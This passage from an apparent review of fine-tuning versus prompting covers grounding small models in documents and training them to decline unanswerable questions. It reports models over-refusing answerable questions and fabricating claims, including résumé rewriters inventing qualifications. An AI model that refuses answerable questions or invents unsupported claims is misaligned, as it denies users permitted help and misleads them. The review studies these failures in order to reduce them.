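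The companies trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA and then used an automatic method to improve its prompt.

| Accuracy on | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card names | 76.2% | 100% | 50.7% |
| Fees | 95.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Interest rates | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Rewards | 97.6% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Performance | 85.3% | 99.8% | 98.4% |

The paper states that the trained model matches or exceeds GPT-4.1 mini throughout, but the trained model's rewards score is slightly lower. The paper also gives the untrained model's fee accuracy as 96.7% in one place and 95.1% in another. More seriously, the companies changed the data, tags and prompt together without testing each separately, so the title's claim about tags remains unproven. Balanced data alone could account for much of the improvement in fee accuracy. The tests were offline simulations,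 and the paper does not give their size.

A developer can check whether a model could answer training questions without reading the evidence by counting how often each answer appears for each type of question. If "five" is the answer to 80% of the training questions about carry-over limits, a model can ignore the policy, always answer "five", and be right 80% of the time. Adding counterfactual copies of the policy, with different limits and answers to match, removes this shortcut.

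### Too little variety

Strict filtering can also leave a dataset with too many easy examples. *FaithLens* (2025) warns of this risk when filtering a faithfulness checker's training data for correct labels, so its method also selects for variety in the documents and claims. The same could happen with answer data, because a teacher is most reliable on simple questions answered by one explicit fact. If the filter keeps only those, the model gets no practice with exceptions or conditions.

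Models also repeat answers from their training data. *DisentQA* (2022) describes models trained to answer from altered passages, from memory, or from both. When they answered from memory, 74% to 82% of their answers had appeared as answers in the fine-tuning data. A training set with many questions but few distinct answers could encourage this repetition.

The television study seems to point the other way, since its less varied questions worked better, but its main tests used the same manual as the training data. Deußer and colleagues tested a change in document type by training three models on Abu Dhabi's financial rules and then asking them about Australian case law. Two of the three did worse than before training. One of these, Gemma 2 2B, had learned to write terse, rulebook-style answers, which covered 1.3% of the obligations in the supplied passages, down from 15.1% before training.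 Variety in documents and answer types therefore probably matters more than variety in wording.

### How many pairs are enough

Studies of evidence-grounded training have used anything from 150 pairs to nearly 100,000.

| Study | Base model | Training examples | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deußer and colleagues | Three models, 2B to 7B | 150–200 | Combined answer score up 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
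| Lewis and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 416 | Answers with a hallucination down from 13 to 7 in 100 |
| Lee, Lin and Tan | Llama 3.1 8B | About 1,320 | Faulty answers down from 38 to 3 in about 165 |
| Katerenchuk and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 98,648 | Answer quality up from 5.7 to 6.2 out of 10; citation quality down from 80 to 73 out of 100 |

The studies' results are not comparable because their tasks and measures differ. The smallest study, by Deußer and colleagues, also has the weakest evidence of grounding. Its score combines how well the passages support the answer, how little the answer contradicts them and how many of their obligations it covers. A Qwen 2.5 7B model that had not been fine-tuned scored almost the same with the passages (0.668) as without them (0.657), even though its answers without them misstated obligations. Deußer and colleagues therefore claim better answers on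 their own rulebooks, but not better grounding.

None of the four studies varied the number of examples while keeping the kind of data the same. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) did so for a related task, in which Qwen3 8B writes questions that help extract information from documents. Training on 10% of each dataset made the model worse than the untrained version when that meant 62 or 220 examples, but better when it meant 500. Training on all 620 or 2,200 examples in the smaller datasets also made it better than the untrained version.

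More data does not always help. When Katerenchuk and colleagues trained on all their data at once, answer quality was 3.3 out of 10 and the model refused nearly half of the questions. Training first on general financial pairs and then on banking conversations and refusals raised quality to 5.9. Their final training run took about 360 GPU-hours and cost $1,800. A bank can afford that, but it is a lot to spend before knowing whether a few hundred pairs would be enough.

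A few hundred pairs can change how a model answers, and between one and two thousand produced the clearest drop in unsupported details, though that result came from artificial errors. The number needed for a particular set of documents has to be found by testing. A company could copy the design in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which fine-tunes models on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples for each of 30 tasks and uses the same test questions throughout each task. The company could start with a small set, measure fabrication and over-refusal after each run, and write more pairs only while the results keep improving.

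## Training a model to decline when the evidence is insufficient

A search system returns passages for almost any question, even when the documents cannot answer it. Developers prepare a model for this by adding training examples in which the evidence lacks the answer and the target response is a refusal. These examples make the model fabricate less, but they can also make it refuse questions it could have answered.

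### Why a model trained only on answers always answers

If every training target is an answer, the model learns always to answer. As with the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues described, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data:

p(refuse | z) = (training pairs with signs z that have a refusal as target) / (all training pairs with signs z)

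where z is whatever the model can detect about an input, such as whether a passage mentions the subject of the question. Without refusals in the data, the best value is zero for every z, however poor the evidence. With unanswerable pairs, the best value depends on z, so the model can lower its loss by learning which signs indicate a missing answer.

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with and without unanswerable questions. They tested the models on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. The documents supported an answer to 610 of the 948 test questions, or 64%. Both models answered all 948 when trained without unanswerable questions, but when these were included, Llama 2 answered 65% and Llama 3 answered 56%.

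A short training run is enough to remove a model's habit of refusing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from Musique, a test that requires combining facts, and gave every question an answer. Refusals fell from 11.8% to zero. Including even a few unanswerable questions in the training data can help preserve the habit. *Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) describes a model that answers questions about sound recordings. About 6.5% of its training questions had no answer. The model refused 69.3% of unanswerable test questions, compared with 51.9% for a version trained without such questions.

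### Ways to make unanswerable pairs

A developer can make these pairs from existing documents. The examples below use the leave policy and the flexitime policy.

| Method | Evidence | Question | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the gold passage | Flexitime policy only | How many leave days can I carry over? | The passages cover flexitime but not carrying over annual leave. |
| Ask about something absent | Leave policy | How much paid parental leave do I get? | The leave policy does not cover parental leave. |
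| Alter a detail | Leave policy | How many days of leave do part-time employees get? | The policy gives a figure for full-time employees only. |
| Invent a term | Leave policy | How do I claim Halden days? | The leave policy does not mention Halden days. |

Removing the gold passage is the easiest method to automate, but another passage may still contain the answer. Training the model to refuse in that case would teach it to over-refuse, so a checker has to read the remaining passages. Song and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the documents supported at least one claim in the reference answer.

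The passages left in an unanswerable training example should be related to the question, because real search systems mostly return related passages. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) reports that T5-Large, an older small model, learned to refuse from questions paired with random passages. It then refused 98.3% of unanswerable questions that came with random passages, but only 0.8% of those that came with related ones. Adding unanswerable questions from SQuAD to the training data raised the second figure to 99.9%. These rates cover only unanswerable questions, so they do not show whether the model also refused too many answerable ones.

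Altering a detail gives the finest control. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to apply 176 kinds of alteration to questions and passages. These create six kinds of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle. Each defect has three levels of severity, and at the lowest level the model should still answer. Muhamed and colleagues built these cases for testing, but training data needs mild alterations too, or a model could learn to refuse whenever a passage looks slightly odd. They warn that a model trained on such cases might learn the patterns of alteration instead of a general skill.

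The wording of the target response also matters. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) argue in *Abstain-R1* that refusals learned through SFT often become stock phrases and that rewording a question can change whether the model refuses. In their 4,600 SFT examples, the target response to an unanswerable question is a refusal followed by a statement of what information is missing or a request for it. This helps the user, since an employee who is told that the policy covers only full-time staff knows what to look for next.

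### Training on terms that do not exist

The largest controlled experiment on invented terms, *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026), uses no documents. The researchers collected 676 made-up terms and checked three search engines and a large body of training text to confirm that nobody used them. A model wrote questions that combined these terms with real ones, along with ordinary questions about real terms, and three large models wrote the answers. An answer passed the checks if it said that the invented term did not exist and did not deny that the real one did. The resulting dataset, HypoTermInstruct, has 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions.

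To test it, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with LoRA, starting from both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each. The control data had 68,856 general instruction examples. The experimental data replaced 12.9% of these with 8,961 HypoTermInstruct examples. They compared the two datasets under 100 random training configurations for each of the four starting models, for a total of 800 runs. The table shows the median difference between paired runs, in percentage points.

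| Starting model | HypoTerm score | FActScore | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The HypoTerm score measures how well a model handles questions containing invented terms from topics held out of training. Gemma improved greatly and Llama hardly at all, so the abstract's range of "0.19% to 25.91%" combines two very different results. Factual accuracy and general knowledge changed little, and safety scores fell significantly only for the base models. Over-refusal also increased little. Explicit refusals of questions about real terms rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, while answers that ignored the terms altogether became rarer.

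This training teaches a model to decline closed-book questions about unfamiliar terms, and Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel did not test it with supplied evidence. A model given documents should decline when they lack the answer, and the familiarity of a term is often a poor guide to that. "Parental leave" is a familiar term, but the leave policy does not cover it. The name of an internal scheme may be unfamiliar even though a passage explains it fully, so a model that refuses unfamiliar names would refuse wrongly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites earlier work in which refusal learned through instruction tuning transferred poorly between domains, so this training may not carry over to new subjects.

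Another problem is that the targets teach a model to say that an unfamiliar thing does not exist. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with questions about items added to the game *Minecraft* after the date of the documents the models could search. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and would therefore give none. The item exists and gives four points. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as an error even when it is true, because the model had no evidence for it. The target in the table above, "The leave policy does not mention Halden days", makes no claim about whether Halden days exist.

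### Evidence that is related but not sufficient

Joren and colleagues give a definition of sufficient context that helps in labelling pairs. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. For a question about Bob's birthplace, the fact that his mother was born in New York is not sufficient. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The answer does not have to be true, so an outdated leave policy is still sufficient evidence for a question about carrying over leave days.

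A labeller needs only the question and the context to judge whether the context is sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. It rated the retrieved context as sufficient for only 44% of questions in the HotpotQA development set.

Joren and colleagues used these labels to test whether fine-tuning could teach Mistral 7B to refuse. For each of two datasets, they trained it with LoRA on three versions of a 2,000-example training set. The first kept all the original answers. The second replaced a random 20% of the answers with "I don't know". The third also replaced 20%, but only where the context was insufficient. All the models in the table received retrieved passages.

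| Training | Musique: correct | Musique: refused | Musique: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: refused | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% refusals, random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 20% refusals, insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

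Adding refusals restored very little of the lost caution, and the trained models gave more wrong answers than the untrained one. The experiment's design probably explains much of this. About 1,120 of the 2,000 HotpotQA examples must have had insufficient context, since they came from the development set. Joren and colleagues changed the answers to refusals in 400 of these, so the other 720 or so still trained the model to answer without enough evidence. By the formula above, even a model that recognised every insufficient context would learn to refuse in only 36% of those cases. Joren and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which gives no credit for refusing, and they found that results varied widely between checkpoints.

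Keeping those answers made some sense because the models were allowed to use parametric knowledge. Large models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing between a few options. A company that wants every answer to rest on its documents would count those answers as fabrications, and should use a refusal as the training target for every question with insufficient context.

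### Trust-Align

Song and colleagues did apply one rule throughout, making the target a refusal whenever the documents support no part of the answer. For their method, Trust-Align, they paired about 10,000 questions from three public datasets with different combinations of relevant and irrelevant documents, giving about 70,000 inputs. For unanswerable inputs, they chose documents similar to those containing the answer. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B then responded to every input, and about 40,000 of its responses had errors. It answered 13,067 questions that it should have refused and refused 8,786 that it should have answered.

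Song and colleagues kept the worst half of these errors and paired each with a correct response, which gave 19,000 pairs. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train models to make the correct response more probable relative to the faulty one. On a combined score for correctness, refusals and citations, the DPO models beat the other methods tested in 26 of 27 comparisons, and also beat models trained with SFT alone in 26 of 27.

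The combined score gives little information about over-refusal, but the published F1 scores and shares of questions answered are enough to calculate both refusal rates on ASQA.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused: SFT | Unanswerable questions refused: DPO | Over-refusal: SFT | Over-refusal: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 28% | 42% | 10% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54% | 74% | 26% | 50% |
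| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 42% | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% | 62% | 24% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 65% | 20% | 32% |

In every row, correct refusals and over-refusals rise or fall together. For Llama 3 8B, DPO increased correct refusals by 14 points and over-refusals by 12, while the average F1 for answering and refusing barely changed (66.1 to 65.5). DPO therefore seems to have changed how readily this model refuses more than how well it judges evidence. On the other two test sets, where most questions are unanswerable, the SFT version of Llama 3 8B refused 83% to 88% of unanswerable questions but also about half of the answerable ones. An automatic check decided which questions were answerable, so some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

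### The share of unanswerable pairs

The share of unanswerable pairs affects how a model treats doubtful cases. Suppose that the passages look only loosely relevant in 60% of unanswerable pairs and 15% of answerable ones, and that the model cannot distinguish these cases any further. If unanswerable pairs make up a share s of the data, the loss is lowest at

p(refuse | loosely relevant) = 0.60s / (0.60s + 0.15(1 − s))

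This is 0.31 when s is 10%, 0.53 when it is 22% and 0.63 when it is 30%. A model that chooses the more probable option would answer all the doubtful questions at 10% and refuse them all at 22%. Refusing them would avoid many fabrications, but the model would also refuse 15% of the questions it could have answered. Raising the share does not help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which requires better examples, such as the same question with and without its gold passage.

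Katerenchuk and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable examples in the training data for their banking model, which is based on Gemma 3 12B. They tried every even percentage from 10% to 30% and report that 22% gave the best balance. With too few, the model gave plausible but unsupported answers. Above 26%, it refused many more questions that it could have answered. They give no scores for the individual percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

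The figure of 22% is also hard to reproduce. Their dataset has 17,795 refusal examples among 98,648, which is 18%. All of these belong to the second stage of training, where they make up 46%. Katerenchuk and colleagues also compared training orders and data sources on 258 banking questions, and their percentages give these approximate counts:

| Training data | Refusals | Correct refusals | Over-refusals |
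|---|---|---|---|
| Public and synthetic data only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banking data only | 45 | 24 | 21 |
| Everything at once | 120 | 47 | 73 |
| In two stages | 34 | 19 | 15 |

The model trained on everything at once and the model trained in two stages received the same examples, yet one refused more than three times as often as the other. The order of training can therefore matter as much as the share. The counts also cast doubt on the claim that the final model, which refused 12.0% of the questions, is well calibrated. One model correctly refused about 47 questions, so at least 18% of the test must have been unanswerable. The two-stage model in the table must have answered at least 28 of the unanswerable questions. Katerenchuk and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's refusal rate of 20.2% as over-refusal, but that rate is close to the 18% minimum.

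Other studies have trained on similar shares of refusals with very different results. Joren and colleagues used 20% and got a model that refused about 2% of questions. Lewis and colleagues added 100 refusals to 416 pairs, or 19% of the total, and got their highest number of good answers. A developer can start near 20% and adjust the share after testing.

Larger models still face the trade-off. Across the models that Muhamed and colleagues tested on single-passage questions, all from 2025 or earlier, those that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78). GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of necessary refusals but refused over 60% of answerable questions. When models also had to give the right reason for refusing, the best score was 73.0% with one passage and 47.4% with several. On the same measure, OLMo 2 scored 5.1% with one billion parameters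 and 19.3% with 32 billion. At seven billion parameters, its DPO version scored 3.4 times as high as its SFT version, so training after SFT can change this behaviour considerably.

The acceptable rate of over-refusal depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If an invented answer is c times as harmful as an unnecessary refusal, a model should refuse whenever the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 20% when c is 4. Fine-tuning fixes this threshold in the weights, so changing it requires retraining. Joren and colleagues instead used a separate error predictor that combines the model's confidence with a label for whether the evidence is sufficient. Developers can adjust the predictor's threshold at any time. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this method raised the share answered correctly by 2 to 10 percentage points. The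 smallest of these models had 27 billion parameters, and the labels came from another model with 24 billion, which is a large addition to a system built around a small model.

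## Fine-tuning compared with instructions in the prompt

A developer can tell a model in the prompt to decline when the documents lack the answer, instead of training it to do so. An instruction takes minutes to write, so training is worthwhile only if it achieves something an instruction does not. The most direct comparison is in *From Evidence to Judgment*, where Mishra and colleagues gave four models the same questions, documents and prompts before and after fine-tuning.

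### The same prompts before and after training

Each training target begins with what the researchers call a think trace. In this trace, the model labels each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting one, or irrelevant, and notes the key fact in each useful document. It then classifies the set of documents by whether they agree, complement each other, express conflicting opinions, include outdated information, or include misinformation. The target ends with either an answer that cites documents by number or a fixed refusal, "CANNOT ANSWER, INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE". For example, given last year's leave policy with a carry-over limit of three days and this year's with a limit of five, the model would classify the conflict as outdated information and answer five.

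Mishra and colleagues used QLoRA to train Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 862 examples, 272 of them refusals. Each example appeared in several forms, such as the whole trace or the document labels alone, giving about 13,000 training inputs. The test set had 736 other questions, 128 of them unanswerable from the documents.

They ran every model with three prompts. The longest, at 1,965 words, contains detailed rules for labelling documents, recognising conflicts, refusing and formatting the output. A 195-word version condenses these rules. The shortest, at 40 words, contains only the instructions to answer from the documents, combine partial evidence, and abstain if necessary information is still missing.

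Without training, no model reached a refusal F1 above 0.429 with any of these prompts. After training, none fell below 0.826. With the 40-word prompt, the untuned models scored at most 0.031, while the tuned ones did about as well as with the longest. The published refusal rates also make it possible to calculate over-refusal. These are the rates with the 1,965-word prompt:

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused: untuned | Unanswerable questions refused: tuned | Over-refusal: untuned | Over-refusal: tuned |
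|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 96% | 28% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 24% | 100% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 98% | 13% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 100% | 3% | 9% |

In the Trust-Align results, correct refusals and over-refusals rose and fell together. Here, tuned Qwen 7B and Llama refused more unanswerable questions and fewer answerable ones, which a general shift towards refusing cannot explain. Size did not help the untuned models much, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen refused about as few unanswerable questions as the eight-billion-parameter Llama. Answering every question would be the right choice 82.6% of the time. The best untuned result for choosing correctly between answering and refusing was 85.5%, compared with 92.7% to 97.6% for the tuned models.

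### What could exaggerate the gap

Some of the gap with the 40-word prompt may come from how the scoring program detects a refusal, which Mishra and colleagues do not describe. The two longer prompts contain the exact refusal phrase, but the 40-word prompt does not. If the program searches for that phrase, an untuned model that wrote "the documents do not say" would get no credit for refusing. This makes the results with the longer prompts more trustworthy. Even with those prompts, the untuned models failed to refuse at least 37% of the unanswerable questions, and Llama refused only two of the 128 with the 195-word prompt.

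All three prompts also favour answering over refusing. The longest forbids refusing if any document supports an answer, and says that disagreement between documents is no reason to refuse. These rules are sensible, but a prompt that put more weight on refusing might have raised the untuned models' scores. An untuned model with seven billion parameters also had to follow a long specification for the trace while deciding whether to answer. The experiment compares training with only three prompts, and a developer who tuned the wording for one untuned model could probably get better results.

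The tuned models' training included all three prompts, which makes their steadiness across those prompts less impressive. They had learned to produce the trace and the refusal phrase after those same 40 words. How they would respond to an unfamiliar prompt is unknown.

The most serious doubt is that a tuned model could score well by refusing whatever resembles Trust-Align, the data that Song and colleagues built, without judging the evidence. An untuned model has had no chance to learn that shortcut. No question appears in both the training and test sets, but all 128 unanswerable test questions derive from Trust-Align, and so do some of the refusals used in training. The answerable test questions come from other collections, mostly with documents found by live web search. A model could also recognize the Trust-Align documents by their distinct format for web addresses.

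The tuned models responded to the evidence to some extent. When they wrongly refused an answerable question, on average 12% to 20% of its documents supported an answer, compared with 41% to 43% when they answered one. They therefore probably did not rely on the shortcut alone, but this difference does not show how much the shortcut contributed to refusal rates near 100%. A cleaner test would create unanswerable questions by removing the supporting documents from answerable ones, so that both kinds had the same origin. Until someone runs that test, a company should expect a smaller improvement on its own documents.

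### Finding the right answer

Training did not make the models consistently better at finding the right answer. Mishra and colleagues measured this on the 487 test questions that had a single correct conclusion and a reference answer, counting a response as correct if it gave that answer as its own. After training, the score rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and prompt and fell in the other five.

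The direction depended largely on the prompt. With the longest prompt, training helped all four models, and Qwen 7B rose from 56.1% to 68.7%. With the shortest, training lowered the score of three models, and Qwen 7B fell from 75.7% to 68.6%. The long prompt thus seems to have hindered the untuned models, and training removed the hindrance. The fairest comparison gives each version whichever of the three prompts suits it best:

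| Model | Correct answers, untuned | Correct answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 78.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 64.4% |

Over-refusal explains some of the loss, because a refusal counts as a missed answer. With the 40-word prompt, the tuned Qwen 7B refused 18 answerable questions, which could account for at most about half of its seven-point fall. Another possible reason is that the score credits correct answers recalled from memory, even if the documents don't support them. A model trained to keep to its documents would give fewer of those answers. That part of the loss is harmless for a company that counts unsupported answers as fabrications.

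### A grounding score that depends on citations

The abstract of *From Evidence to Judgment* reports a much larger difference in grounding. With the 40-word prompt, untuned models scored at most 0.11 and tuned models scored 0.86 to 0.88 on the answerable questions they chose to answer. If this score measured fabrication, it would mean that nearly everything the untuned models wrote was unsupported.

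A claim earns credit only if a document supports it and the answer cites that document. The 40-word prompt doesn't mention citations, but the tuned models had been trained to write them. The untuned models cited a source for only 4% to 14% of their supported claims, so they got no credit for the rest. When they did cite a source, it was the right one about as often as for the tuned models, or slightly more often.

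The 195-word prompt does request citations, and with it most of the gap disappears. Because the published averages include unanswerable questions that a model answered, Mishra and colleagues calculated the range within which each score must lie on answerable questions alone:

| Model | 40 words, untuned | 40 words, tuned | 195 words, untuned | 195 words, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0–0.04 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.69–0.85 | 0.85–0.86 |
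| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0–0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.09 | 0.88 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0–0.10 | 0.86 | 0.71–0.90 | 0.83 |

Qwen 32B and Llama did at least as well without training. Llama's share of correct answers was also almost the same with the 195-word prompt (72.0%) as with the 40-word prompt (71.0%), which would be surprising if its answers were no longer based on the documents. The collapse is therefore mostly a matter of format. A developer who wants citations from an untuned model can first try asking for them in the prompt.

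All four untuned models had higher published grounding scores with 195 words of instructions than with 1,965. The scores are generous for every model, because the judge models were instructed to count a document as support when in doubt. Even by this standard, about one in eight claims from the tuned models lacked a cited document that supported it.

### Worked examples, reading notes and shorter targets

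Mishra and colleagues also tried two prompting methods on the three smaller models without training them. In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes several examples with the reasoning written out. In Chain-of-Note, the model writes a short note on each document before answering.

The models using Chain-of-Note refused none of the 128 unanswerable questions. The original method also lets a model try its own knowledge before answering "unknown", so it is poorly suited to a company's internal documents. Results with worked examples were better but uneven. The over-refusal rates below are calculated from the published F1 scores.

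| Model, untuned, with worked examples | Unanswerable questions refused | Over-refusal | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 4% | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 9% | 0.302 |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 18% | 0.525 |

Mistral's score of 0.525 is higher than 0.429, the best untuned result with the three main prompts, so other prompts can do better than those three. It is still far below 0.826, the lowest score after training. The same examples made Mistral refuse more than twice as often as the other two models, so a prompt that works well for one small model may work badly for another.

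Training without the trace achieved most of the gain. Mishra and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen 7B again on the same 862 examples, this time with only the final answer or refusal as the target. These are the results with the 40-word prompt:

| Model and training target | Unanswerable questions refused | Over-refusal | Refusal F1 | Average output, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 1% | 0.3% | 0.015 | 281 |
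| Llama 3.1 8B, answer only | 93% | 9% | 0.796 | 241 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trace and answer | 99% | 3% | 0.934 | 2,425 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 2% | 0.2% | 0.031 | 377 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, answer only | 84% | 9% | 0.743 | 254 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trace and answer | 90% | 3% | 0.881 | 2,495 |

Adding the trace mainly cut over-refusal, by about two thirds. A model that has just labelled two documents as supporting an answer has a clear reason not to refuse. But the trace may not explain the whole reduction, because the models trained on it were also trained to label documents and name conflicts as separate tasks, and had 27 or 48 extra examples. Mishra and colleagues plan to train a model on the same labels without the trace, which would separate these effects.

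### A guardrail on a large model

Takano's résumé study measures how much a carefully written prohibition can achieve when the model follows instructions well. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large model, without fine-tuning. The system processed ten invented résumés, each paired with two job advertisements, three times under each of three conditions, for 180 runs. The conditions were an ordinary prompt, the same prompt with a guardrail, and the ordinary prompt followed by human review.

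The guardrail forbade unsupported additions, inflated qualifications, reinterpreting experience in one field as experience in another, and covering up gaps. It cut the share of résumés with fabrications from 96.7% to 50.0% and the average number of fabrications per résumé from 6.80 to 0.92. The model stopped inventing names or contact details and stopped dropping qualifying words such as "basic". Of the roughly 55 remaining fabrications in 60 résumés, 40 were new claims with no basis in the original, even though the guardrail forbade them.

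Each advertisement also contained, as a trap, a requirement that the original résumé did not meet. With the ordinary prompt, the model wrote résumés implying that the candidate met it in 47% of cases, compared with 5% with the guardrail. The model kept 99.2% of the original claims with the guardrail and 97.6% without it, so the improvement did not come from writing less. With the guardrail, the rewritten résumés matched the advertisements slightly less well, scoring 4.55 out of 5 instead of 4.88. Some of that loss is desirable, because invented qualifications had inflated the higher score.

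Human review did no better by these measures. Takano, the only reviewer, corrected the résumés against a list of true claims, but 75.0% still contained a fabrication, and the average was 2.82 fabrications per résumé. Review did remove every invented identity and nearly all the traps. The figures depend on a Gemini judge, which was right on 18 of the 20 outputs that Takano checked by hand. One of its two errors was a false alarm on a guardrail output, so the 50.0% is approximate. In a smaller run without the guardrail, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, fabricated in 18 of 20 outputs (90.0%).

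A guardrail that leaves errors in half of a strong model's outputs is unlikely to do better on a weak model. But no one has run this test on a small model, with or without fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning or prompt instructions work better for résumés.

### Instructions that nearly eliminated invention

Much stronger evidence for prompting comes from biology. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe software for planning where and how to insert a gene into the human genome. They wrote 40 planning requests, each requiring six numbers that only a specialised computation can supply, such as the predicted count of unintended insertion sites. Three models received the requests without access to the software, so any such number they gave was fabricated.

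| Model | Numbers invented when the prompt requested estimates | Numbers invented when the prompt required refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion parameters) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 97.1% | 2.1% |

The second prompt included a one-sentence instruction not to guess and to write "REFUSE" for any value the models could not determine without a validated tool or dataset. With this instruction, even the model with 1.5 billion parameters invented only five of 240 numbers, which is better than the result for any untuned model in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

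The two prompts are opposite extremes, however. The first asked for the model's "best numeric estimate" in every field, so a model that supplied one was following instructions. Ali and colleagues did not test a neutral prompt, which would probably have produced fewer invented answers than the first. More importantly, none of the scored fields had an answer the models could know, so a model that wrote "REFUSE" everywhere would get a perfect score. The test therefore cannot detect over-refusal. The models did not have to decide which fields the evidence supported, as they did in the document experiment, where the untuned models got that decision wrong.

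Ali and colleagues do not regard the instruction as a guarantee. They found no inventions in 240 fields, but their 95% bound is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%. The six fields of one request are not independent, so counting requests is more cautious. By the same formula, zero failures in 40 requests is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%. Ali and colleagues also point out that a developer would have to repeat the test for every new model. The small model's five failures do not prove that small models follow the instruction less reliably, because the differences between the three models were not statistically significant.

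When the three models could call the software, and a program checked every number against the software's output, none of them invented anything. But the small model avoided fabrication mostly because it left much of the task undone. It obtained only 27% of the required values through the software, compared with 81% and 84% for the larger models.

In a second résumé study, instructions alone appear to remove fabrication entirely. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1 nano rewrite 25 invented résumés for job advertisements designed to encourage fabrication. They tested five layers of protection, including rules in the prompt, a program that reverses suspicious changes, and a second model that reviews the result. Their detectors found 62 errors without protection and none with only the prompt rules. With all five layers, they found three errors, two of which were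 probably false alarms.

These detectors catch much less than Takano's judge did. They check for technologies newer than the job in question, cloud services absent from the original, missing bullet points, and altered employers or job titles. They would miss an invented sales figure or certificate in a bullet point. None of the rules quoted in the paper mentions cloud services, although 55 of the 62 original errors involved them. The model may have changed less of the text once it had strict rules, but the study did not measure how useful the rewritten résumés were. The two prompts could therefore be equally good, even though the detectors found no errors here after the rules were added and half of Takano's résumés contained fabrications.

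Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that prompt rules alone fail with weaker models and at higher temperatures, but they tested the rules alone only on GPT-4.1 nano at temperature 0. For the other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, they compared no protection with all five layers of protection. With all the layers active, the number of anachronistic technologies in GPT-4.1 nano's output rose from one to four as the temperature went from 0 to 1, which is weak evidence that the model followed its prompt less reliably. It is still unknown whether the rules alone would work on Llama, but a small experiment could answer this.

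### When an instruction is enough

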